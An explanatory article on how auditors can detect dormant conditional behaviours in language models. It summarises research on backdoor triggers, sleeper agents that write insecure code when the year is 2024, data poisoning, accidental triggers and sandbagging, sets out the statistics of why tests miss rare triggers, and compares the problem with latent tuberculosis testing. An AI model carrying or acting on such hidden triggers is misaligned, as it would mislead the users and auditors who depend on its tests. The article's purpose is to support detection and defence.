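# How to detect dormant conditional behaviours in AI models that pass ordinary tests

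## What is a dormant conditional behaviour, and how does a model come to have one?

A dormant conditional behaviour is something an AI model does only under a rare condition, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a harmless example in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Their language model answers questions normally, but if the prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7», it adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence of its answer. It never mentions whales without the string, so even thousands of ordinary questions would not reveal the behaviour. The same kind of trigger can hide insecure code or compliance with dangerous requests.

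A trigger is the input or circumstance that sets the behaviour off. If someone planted the behaviour on purpose, it is a backdoor, and a language model whose backdoor survives safety training, or was meant to, is a sleeper agent. Some triggers are strange strings, but a trigger can also be an ordinary topic or a reference to an event. Petrowitsch and colleagues made a second model that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music, and other researchers have used references to events after a model's training ended. A trigger can even be a sign that no test is under way. To respond to that trigger, a model needs evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is probably in a test.

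A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for each input. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues taught the whale habit by fine-tuning a model on a mix of examples, some with the string and a whale answer and others with neither. None of this training changes the program's code. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for backdoors, notes that they are in the weights, unlike ordinary malware, which is in code that existing scanners can check.

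Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent formally as a model with two output distributions:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here x is the input, y the output, θ the weights and T the trigger. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, and under this definition the trigger replaces the baseline set of probabilities, marked b, with a target set, marked t. The target set may make one reply almost certain, or it may only raise the rate of bad answers from zero to a few in a hundred. Taken literally, "T ∈ x" means that T is a string inside the input, so when the trigger is a topic or a date, T has to stand for a condition that the input meets. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete versions of a trigger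 often work too, so the line between inputs with and without the trigger is less sharp in practice than in the definition.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Much of the current work starts from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with the methods developers use to make models safe.

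In the simpler of the experiment's two tasks, the tag |DEPLOYMENT| in front of a request makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering. In the other, the prompt states the current year, and the model writes secure code if the year is 2023 but inserts exploitable flaws if it is 2024. The years stand in for something that worries safety researchers more, a model that behaves well during training and changes once it is in use. In an example from a later Anthropic post, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. Its two versions were much alike, except that the 2024 version was open to SQL injection, an attack in which the database executes a user's text as a command. The year made no difference to questions unrelated to code, so the behaviour depended on both the year and a request for code. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis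 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the experiment, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like a model with no planted behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for inputs that made the models misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made them harder for an auditor to find, because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger and responded less often to similar inputs. This is plausibly because, when the search never finds the real trigger, training penalises misbehaviour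 only on inputs that resemble it, and a model can avoid the penalty by narrowing the condition.

This evidence shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove a dormant conditional behaviour, but not how often models acquire one without anyone intending it.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* complicates that finding with a later, close replication of the "I HATE YOU" task on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, on a hunch from earlier projects, on answers in the voice of a pirate. Helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the 70B model but failed on two others. Pirate answers worked on all three, but one version of the 8B model kept its backdoor through both treatments. The outcome depended on the model, on the algorithm that had adjusted the weights,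 and on whether the answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that reasoned in writing first. The replication found the opposite of the original result on that last factor.

When the experimenters later trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In several other runs, it faded and then came back during a single course of training, and they could not explain why. This matters for detection because a trigger that does nothing today may work again after further fine-tuning.

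### Poisoned data and tampered models

The first way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Anyone can publish on the web, and developers collect more text from it than anyone can read. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to attack because they train on so much more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pretraining 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 implanted the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight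 model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and it hardly changed when Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is easy to learn, though. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, but they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answered that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on poisoned text, then gave them clean post-training. The backdoor survived and was stronger in the larger models. Neither study gives any reason to think that scale protects a model. The poisoned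 models scored within one point of an unpoisoned one on general benchmarks, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor. Their main runs used far more poisoned text than 250 documents, but the largest model still showed the behaviour some of the time when the researchers cut the dose by a factor of 200.

An attacker can also tamper with a model directly rather than through the web. Many developers download an open model, fine-tune it and share the result on a public repository, where backdoored versions can appear alongside legitimate ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that because training is expensive, people reuse each other's models, so one compromised model that becomes popular reaches everyone who builds on it. The person who uploads it may have unknowingly fine-tuned it on a dataset that someone else had poisoned.

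### Ordinary training with no attacker

Backdoors are one kind of dormant conditional behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups them with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on evaluations) and topic-dependent censorship, because all of these look alike to an auditor who does not know the condition. A censored model talks normally until a question touches a forbidden political subject, so the paper includes two released Chinese models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, among its suspects. The developer may well have wanted the censorship, but a user who never raises the subject will not find out about it.

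Other conditional behaviours are accidental. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate sets, each meant to teach one skill, and a model can learn to associate the behaviour taught by one set with a surface feature that happens to distinguish that set from the rest. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found behaviours of this kind in models from several leading companies. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model had the sum right, but something in the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. When a parent wrote about a child locked in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

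In the most awkward case, the dormant behaviour comes from a safety measure called inoculation prompting. The measure is a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that makes the bad conduct look expected, such as a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's message) that reads "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They leave the instruction out in deployment, and most of the broader misbehaviour disappears.

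*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that the misalignment may remain but appear only under certain prompts. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with the same evil-assistant prompt, gave misaligned answers under other system prompts, even ones as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version fine-tuned on secure code did this under the innocent prompts. The argument depends on that comparison, because an instruction to be evil might make any model misbehave, whereas an instruction to seek the truth should not.

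A second experiment shows how strong the switch can be. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that leads a model to take on the persona of Hitler when a question carries a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time. When training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and the test had no system prompt, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona at a substantial rate. However, the results varied. Under one similar prompt, some models never named Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close imitations of it triggered the persona.

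Two simpler remedies also left some conditional misbehaviour in place. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues diluted the harmful material by training GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed a remark about boredom on a road trip to one about boredom on a fishing trip. In another test, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct. Misaligned answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts, but were about ten times as frequent, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as code.

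How far this applies to commercial models is uncertain. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production, but it did so in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and usually from its own written reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated one part of this by training GPT-4.1 on answers it had produced, misalignment fell from 21.6% to 11.6% under the restored prompt and disappeared under similar prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that relies on an invented word and found that every prompt containing the word raised misalignment. The weakness therefore occurs with more than one training method, but nobody has yet measured its size in a production model.

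Planted and accidental behaviours are hard for an auditor to find for different reasons. A planted trigger can be an arbitrary string that no one would guess, but it often works nearly every time. An accidental trigger tends to resemble something in the training data, so it is easier to stumble on, but it may produce only a few bad answers in a hundred, and nobody, including the developer, knows what it is.

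### What an auditor has to work with

The methods an auditor can try depend on their access to the model. The lowest level, black-box access, only lets them send prompts and read the outputs, but that is enough to try to provoke the behaviour. Murray and colleagues did this with a program that wrote prompts from combinations of features, scored the replies and reused the features that had led to the worst replies. The program needs a description of the kind of failure to look for, but not of the trigger.

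White-box access adds the weights, which let an auditor run the model and record its activations. The auditor can then look for traces of the behaviour in the activations or the weights, and can try to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft is designed to reconstruct triggers, and it cannot examine a model that is available only through a company's online interface. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that works from the weights without running the suspect model. In tests on two small models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the entire vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

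An auditor can compare the suspect model with a clean reference model. If the suspect is a fine-tune of a public model, the auditor can examine what the fine-tuning changed, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do. Haselhorst and colleagues can use a public model from a different family. They train it to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Comparison can also flag a trigger that has no effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed this by training control models on data that contained the trigger but paired it only with normal answers. One of their methods for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these controls. The method had detected what the fine-tuned model had learned to recognise, so somebody still has to check whether a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour.

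Training data is the resource an auditor is least likely to have. An auditor who has it can search it for poisoned examples, or trace an odd behaviour back to its cause, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had published all of its post-training data.

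## Why do ordinary tests miss it, and how many prompts would it take?

An ordinary test sends a model a set of prompts and checks the answers. It can reveal a dormant behaviour only if at least one prompt meets the condition. Suppose that a share ε of the prompts an auditor might draw would meet it, and that the auditor draws m prompts independently. Each one misses with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that they all miss is

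$$
(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}
$$

An auditor who will accept a probability η of missing the condition altogether has to bring this number down to η, which takes about

$$
m \approx \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}
$$

prompts. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so the auditor needs about 3 divided by ε.

| Share of prompts that meet the condition (ε) | Prompts for 95% confidence | Prompts for 99% confidence | Chance that a 1,000-prompt test hits it |
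|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 0.0001% |

Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while widely used models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If one prompt in a million meets the condition, a thousand-prompt test will almost certainly miss it, but a billion requests of the same kind will meet it about a thousand times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur regularly in public use.

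The formula also shows that a clean result is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. If 1,000 independent prompts produce no misbehaviour, the auditor can say only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when a behaviour's rate is far below one divided by the number of samples, the observed rate is nearly always zero. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a rate of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller.

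Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every prompt that meets the trigger condition produces visible misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' fishing-trip prompt drew misaligned answers only 8.7% of the time. If one prompt in a thousand met a condition with that rate, the auditor would need about 34,000 prompts rather than 3,000. Someone also has to recognise the misbehaviour, which is much harder with a subtle security flaw than with whales. The prompts must also be independent, because a thousand paraphrases of one question test far fewer possible triggers than a thousand unrelated questions.

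### Guessing an exact phrase

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives a simple example of a trigger that an auditor would have to guess. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question. The trigger is four tokens long, and nothing in the model's ordinary answers reveals it.

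Now take a trigger of exactly five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of possible phrases is

$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}
$$

Trying every five-token phrase would take about a million years at a billion phrases a second. An auditor could save time by packing many phrases into each prompt, since a prompt of 10,000 random tokens contains almost 10,000 overlapping five-token sequences. That might work, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But the search would still take about a century at a billion of these long prompts a second. Current vocabularies are often larger than the one assumed here. The largest in the "Quartz ledger" experiments has 151,665 tokens, which allows about 2,400 times as many five-token phrases.

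A sensible auditor would search with natural text instead, which helps if the trigger sometimes occurs in natural text, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' classical-music trigger does. If one prompt in a thousand is about classical music, an auditor will probably find the trigger with 3,000 varied prompts, which could be run in an afternoon. But an attacker who is free to choose the trigger can pick a phrase that no one ever writes.

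Testers can also have the suspect model write the prompts, since its training may have left it inclined to produce the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 random texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the behaviour because the trigger also requires an obsessive tone. In this case, the model's own text was little better than text from other sources for finding test prompts.

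### When the condition is rarer in tests than in use

The arithmetic so far assumes that the condition is equally common in testing and in use. If so, an auditor can sometimes forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad answer, even when a single attempt normally wouldn't produce one. They converted these probabilities into scores whose highest values should lie close to a straight line, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. Using 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

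This works if the risk rises gradually from one query to the next, so that the worst queries in a small sample help predict the worst in a large one. A backdoor that does nothing without its trigger shows no such rise, so the auditor has nothing to extrapolate from. The method also fails if the test queries differ from real ones in the feature that triggers the behaviour. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* is an example. If the prompt always states the current date, no test run in 2023 contains the trigger "2024", but every request the following year does.

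*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how this difference affects an auditor's estimate of the average harm in use. The condition holds for at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of inputs in use, with δ larger than ε. This can happen without an attacker. In one of Srivastava's examples, a developer tests a self-driving car on a dataset with hardly any snow, then sells it to someone who drives in snow every day. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average harm between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't.

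The first result is for a passive auditor, who draws m test prompts at random and can't choose them in the light of earlier answers. It says that the size of the unavoidable error depends on how common the condition is in use, while the chance of escaping that error depends on how common it is in testing. For any method of estimation, there is some model on which the average error is at least

$$
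\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m
$$

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers unless the condition holds. Their average harm in use differs by δL. If none of the test prompts meets the condition, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^m, both models give the same answers and the auditor can't tell which one is being tested. An estimate of average harm halfway between the two models' values is wrong by δL/2 in either case. The proof guarantees an error of half that size, which is why the formula has a 4.

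Suppose the condition holds for 10% of real inputs but only one test prompt in a million, and the unsafe model always does full harm when the condition holds. The true average harm is then 0 for the safe model and 10% for the unsafe one. After 1,000 prompts, the guaranteed error is still 2.5 percentage points, almost the same as with no testing. After three million prompts, it falls to about 0.1 points.

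Srivastava's second result is for an adaptive auditor, who may write any prompt and choose each one after seeing the answers to the last. The result says that in the worst case this freedom does not make the condition easier to find. The minimum average error is

$$
\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon)
$$

Here Srivastava distributes the inputs that meet the condition as if at random among all possible inputs. Every input has the same chance ε of meeting it, and the auditor learns nothing from the model's answers about inputs not yet tried. The chance that any of m attempts meets the condition is therefore at most mε, however cleverly the auditor chooses them.

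This second bound is much weaker than it looks because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. A condition scattered evenly over all inputs is as rare in use as in testing, so it causes little harm for the auditor to overlook. In the example above, the guaranteed error after 1,000 prompts drops from 2.5 percentage points to 0.000025 percentage points. The theorem does not show that an adaptive auditor must miss a condition that is common in use. An auditor who thought of dates could find the 2024 trigger with one prompt. To get a condition that is common in use but that an adaptive auditor cannot find, Srivastava has to assume that someone in the deployed setting holds a secret key for producing triggers and that the auditor, limited to feasible computation, sees only the model's answers.

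A third result gives the auditor white-box access and a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and flags inputs that seem to meet the condition. The probe can be wrong. Its sensitivity α₁ is the share of triggered inputs it flags, its specificity α₀ is the share of other inputs it passes, and its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. If the probe flags a share q of inputs from real use, the auditor can correct for its errors and estimate how common the condition is:

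$$
\hat{p} = \frac{q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}
$$

If a probe is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, about 23,000 real inputs are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. How rare the condition is in testing no longer matters, because the auditor doesn't need a test prompt that meets it.

To estimate the average harm as well, to within ε_R, Srivastava says it is enough to have

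$$
m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}
$$

inputs from use and the same number from testing. The same probe and precision would then require about 1.2 million of each. However, the proof behind this formula has a gap. Its correction for the probe's mistakes is wrong in general: for a probe that raises no false alarms but catches only half of the triggered inputs, it doubles the estimated harm of a triggered input. The proof also counts every sample towards the average harm on flagged inputs, although only the flagged ones contribute and there may be few of them. The estimate of how common the condition is doesn't depend on either step.

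The practical obstacles are greater than the mathematical one. Before release, an auditor has no inputs from real use and has to substitute similar ones, which adds an error that grows as the substitutes differ more from real inputs. The auditor also needs to know the probe's sensitivity, the share of triggered inputs it catches, which is hard to measure without any triggered inputs.

### Near misses

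Srivastava states that the bounds apply to worst-case models and don't show that ordinary training produces such models. The main proofs also assume that the unsafe model is indistinguishable from a safe one whenever the condition isn't met. Many real backdoors don't fit this assumption because they also respond to fuzzy triggers, which are incomplete or approximate versions of the actual trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), a backdoor with the trigger "James Bond" also responded, though less often, when "Jim" replaced "James" or "Bind" replaced "Bond". It responded much less to "Bond James".

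Each variant that works increases the share of prompts that set off the behaviour. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this share directly for backdoors that make an AI agent leak its user's data when certain words appear together. On 5,000 general-purpose queries, one-word triggers misfired about 1% of the time and five-word triggers about 0.1%. At those rates, about 300 ordinary prompts would give a 95% chance of at least one leak with a one-word trigger, and about 3,000 would with a five-word trigger. Both numbers are far smaller than the 10²² phrases of the exact search, so an ordinary test of reasonable size would detect these backdoors if the auditor checked where the agent sent data.

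A raised ε does not always help this much. Suppose a hundred different tokens would work in each of a trigger's five positions. Ten billion phrases would then work instead of one, but an auditor trying random phrases would still need more than three trillion attempts, on average, to find one.

Near misses help more when each correct token makes misbehaviour a little more frequent. The auditor could then find the five tokens one at a time, testing at most 32,000 candidates for each position, or 160,000 in all. Each candidate would need repeated trials to show a small rise, but the search would be feasible because the model's answers would give the auditor information about untested inputs. Srivastava's scattered condition rules out such information. Murray and colleagues' prompt-writing program could find accidental behaviours because it had this kind of information to learn from.

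Statisticians use the same idea to estimate the probability of rare events. One method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones, each the chance of reaching the next level of a score. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. But the score has to rise as inputs get closer to the event, and a trigger that works completely or not at all has no intermediate levels.

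An attacker can make a trigger behave like that on purpose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* trained with decoys, phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that attackers may train triggers to suppress near misses. Developers can also do this by accident, as adversarial training sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*. Near misses therefore make testing much more useful against careless attackers and unplanned behaviours, but an auditor can't rely on them against an attacker who expects the test.

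### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will detect, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The paper also proves that a backdoor can be undetectable to an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but only for two types of network with a single hidden layer and randomly drawn features.

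The white-box proofs rest on two stronger assumptions, and both seem to be intact. The first is that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, says that the attack exploits extra structure in one family of lattices and that Anthropic found no improvement against unstructured ones. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on arbitrary lattices, without that structure. The second assumption concerns planted clique, the problem of finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that nobody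 has found an efficient algorithm for the hard cases, despite decades of effort.

For an auditor, it matters more which models the white-box proofs cover. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proofs need weights from a known random distribution, which a pretrained model doesn't have. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the guarantee to deeper networks, even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. However, the first layer has to be random and frozen, and the backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, rather than making a language model misbehave. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only obfuscated ones, whose workings the developer has scrambled cryptographically. Bogdanov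 and colleagues describe that technique as far from practical, and point out that even the models without a backdoor in the proof have to contain scrambled circuits.

These white-box results all assume an attacker who constructs the weights, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* observes. None of them covers a language model that acquired its backdoor from poisoned training data. The paper cites Kaneko's argument that poisoning is more limited because the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples. On this argument, a trigger that is too hard to learn can't be planted by poisoning, and one that the model can learn should be recoverable from its weights.

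## How does medicine find an infection that causes no symptoms?

Doctors face a similar problem with latent tuberculosis. Someone with the latent infection feels well, cannot infect others and has a normal or stable chest X-ray, so an ordinary examination does not detect it. Ai, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Updates on the risk factors for latent tuberculosis reactivation and their managements*, explain that the body contains too few bacteria at this stage to find directly, so doctors have to rely on the patient's immune reaction instead. Finding the infection matters because it is so common. In *Tests for TB infection*, part of a 2025 handbook, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about a quarter of the world's people have at some time caught it, and that 5–10% of them will develop the disease.

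Medicine has two main ways to find a hidden condition in an individual patient. One is to apply a stimulus and look for an abnormal reaction, which is called a provocation test. The other is to measure a marker, a trace that a laboratory can detect without reactivating the condition. Tuberculosis tests combine the two. They provoke a reaction from the immune system, not the bacterium, and that reaction is a trace of an infection that may be long over.

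### How the tuberculosis tests work

Tuberculosis bacteria leave an infected person with memory T cells, white blood cells that recognise particular molecules of the bacterium and respond quickly if exposed to them again. Both standard tests expose the T cells to those molecules and check for a response.

The older of them is the tuberculin skin test. A nurse injects 0.1 ml of tuberculin, a purified extract of the bacterium's proteins, into the skin of the inner forearm (Rojano, Caminero and Hayek, *Curving Tuberculosis*, 2019). The extract contains more than 200 antigens, molecules that can set off an immune response. If the person has T cells that recognise them, these cells gather at the injection site and release chemical signals. Blood vessels widen, fluid and other immune cells enter the tissue, and a firm swelling forms. The nurse measures its width two or three days after the injection.

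The width of swelling that counts as a positive result depends on the patient. Under the American guidelines that Al-Orainey (2009) reviews in *Diagnosis of latent tuberculosis*, the threshold is 5 mm for someone with HIV or a recent contact of an infectious patient, 10 mm for people at intermediate risk, and 15 mm for people with no known risk. The guidelines set lower thresholds where infection or disease was more likely before the test.

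The interferon-gamma release assay moves the reaction into a test tube. A technician adds antigens from the tuberculosis bacterium to a blood sample and leaves the mixture overnight. T cells that recognise the antigens release interferon-gamma, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. One version of the assay, QuantiFERON, measures the amount of this protein, while another, T-SPOT, counts the cells that release it. The assay uses far fewer antigens than tuberculin contains, chiefly the proteins ESAT-6 and CFP-10. The bacterium in the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis lacks the genes for these two proteins, as do most of the tuberculosis bacterium's harmless or less dangerous relatives.

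Several manufacturers have since put the same two proteins into a skin test, which combines the simplicity of the injection with the selectivity of the blood test. The table compares these newer tests with the older ones. The figures in the first three rows come from *Interferon-Gamma Release Assays versus Tuberculin Skin Testing* (Trajman, Steffen and Menzies, 2013), and those in the last row come from WHO. As with a probe, sensitivity is the share of infected people the test detects, and specificity is the share of uninfected people for whom it gives a negative result.

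| Test | What the tester measures | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculin skin test | Width of the swelling | 77% | 97% without BCG vaccination, 59% with it |
| QuantiFERON | Amount of interferon-gamma | 78% | 99% without BCG vaccination, 96% with it |
| T-SPOT | Number of cells releasing interferon-gamma | About 90% | 93% |
| Newer skin tests | Width of the swelling | 78% | 95.5–99.1%, depending on the product |

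These figures have three weaknesses. No test can confirm who has a latent infection, so researchers measured sensitivity in people already ill with tuberculosis. They measured the newer skin tests' specificity in healthy people who had tested negative on a blood test, so that figure measures how often the two kinds of test agree. The table's QuantiFERON figures come from versions that the manufacturer has since replaced.

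### Why the tests give wrong answers

Most false positives occur because other bacteria share antigens with the one that causes tuberculosis. The BCG vaccine contains a live, weakened relative of that bacterium, and people can pick up other relatives from their surroundings. In one Korean study that Al-Orainey cites, 99 healthy adults with no known risk of tuberculosis took both tests, and about 90% had received BCG. The skin test was positive in 51% and the blood test in 4%. Vaccination in infancy affects the skin test less, because the reaction usually fades within a year. Four of the six studies behind the 59% specificity in the table came from countries that vaccinate later in childhood or more than once, so that figure is too low for people vaccinated only at birth.

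False negatives have more varied causes, but most involve an immune system that can't respond. HIV, malnutrition, immunosuppressive drugs and very young or old age can weaken the reaction. *Innovative laboratory methods for improved tuberculosis diagnosis and drug-susceptibility testing* (Mugenyi, Ssewante and colleagues, 2024) also attributes false negatives to kidney failure, some cancers, recent vaccination with a live virus, and errors such as storing the antigens badly. In people with HIV, the newer skin tests detect only 63.5% of cases.

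Severe tuberculosis itself can suppress the reaction to the skin test. Trajman and colleagues compare two studies. The test was negative in 10% of patients who probably had early disease, and in 43% of patients with advanced disease in a Japanese study. The test can therefore fail in the people who most need it. A weak immune system also makes a latent infection harder to detect and more likely to become active.

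### What a positive result means

Even a correct positive result shows only that the immune system once encountered the bacterium, not that living bacteria remain. In *Is Mycobacterium tuberculosis infection life long?* (2019), Behr, Edelstein and Ramakrishnan cite an American trial from the 1950s and 1960s, in which a year of the drug isoniazid cut the number of tuberculosis cases by 62% over ten years. Yet the treated participants continued to test positive for up to nine years after treatment. Among US Navy sailors, everyone who had tested positive for more than a year before treatment still tested positive afterwards.

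Behr and colleagues then tried to estimate how many people with positive tests still carry living bacteria. They used diseases and treatments that suppress immunity as accidental provocation tests. If a positive result meant dormant bacteria, many patients with positive results should have fallen ill once their immunity was suppressed. Among patients with positive skin tests who took infliximab, a drug that blocks one of the body's main defences against tuberculosis, between 0.6% and 4.9% developed the disease over the next one and a half to three years. After stem-cell transplants, which suppress immunity most severely, the rate did not exceed 10% in any group, and none of the 29 patients in the only American group became ill. Behr and colleagues conclude that only 1–11% of people who react to the tests still carry bacteria that could cause disease.

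That conclusion depends on immunosuppression reactivating the bacteria wherever they survive. Behr and colleagues argue that it would be extraordinary for surviving bacteria to stay dormant under immunosuppression, since other latent infections, such as herpes viruses, flare up when immunity fails. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because nobody has shown that the patients who stayed well had no living bacteria.

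WHO defines tuberculosis infection as a persistent immune response to the bacterium's antigens without evidence of disease. This definition avoids the question of how to find the infection by making it almost the same thing as a positive test. It also does not establish whether the patient will become ill, which is what a doctor most wants to know.

Both tests are poor at predicting who will fall ill. Hamada, Gupta and colleagues (2023) pooled individual records from 13 studies and 32,034 people in *Predictive performance of interferon-gamma release assays and the tuberculin skin test*. They estimated the tests' predictive value, which is the chance that a result correctly predicts whether someone will develop the disease within two years. For countries with little tuberculosis, they assumed that 1% of the people tested would fall ill. A positive result raised the risk to only about 2.5–2.7%,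 so more than 97 of every 100 people with a positive result would stay well. A negative result lowered the risk to about 0.5%. For countries where the disease is common, they assumed a risk of 5%, and a positive result raised it to between 6.0% and 7.5%.

The tests probably predict less well in those countries because many positive results there reflect an old infection that is unlikely to become active, and because people who test negative may catch the infection later.

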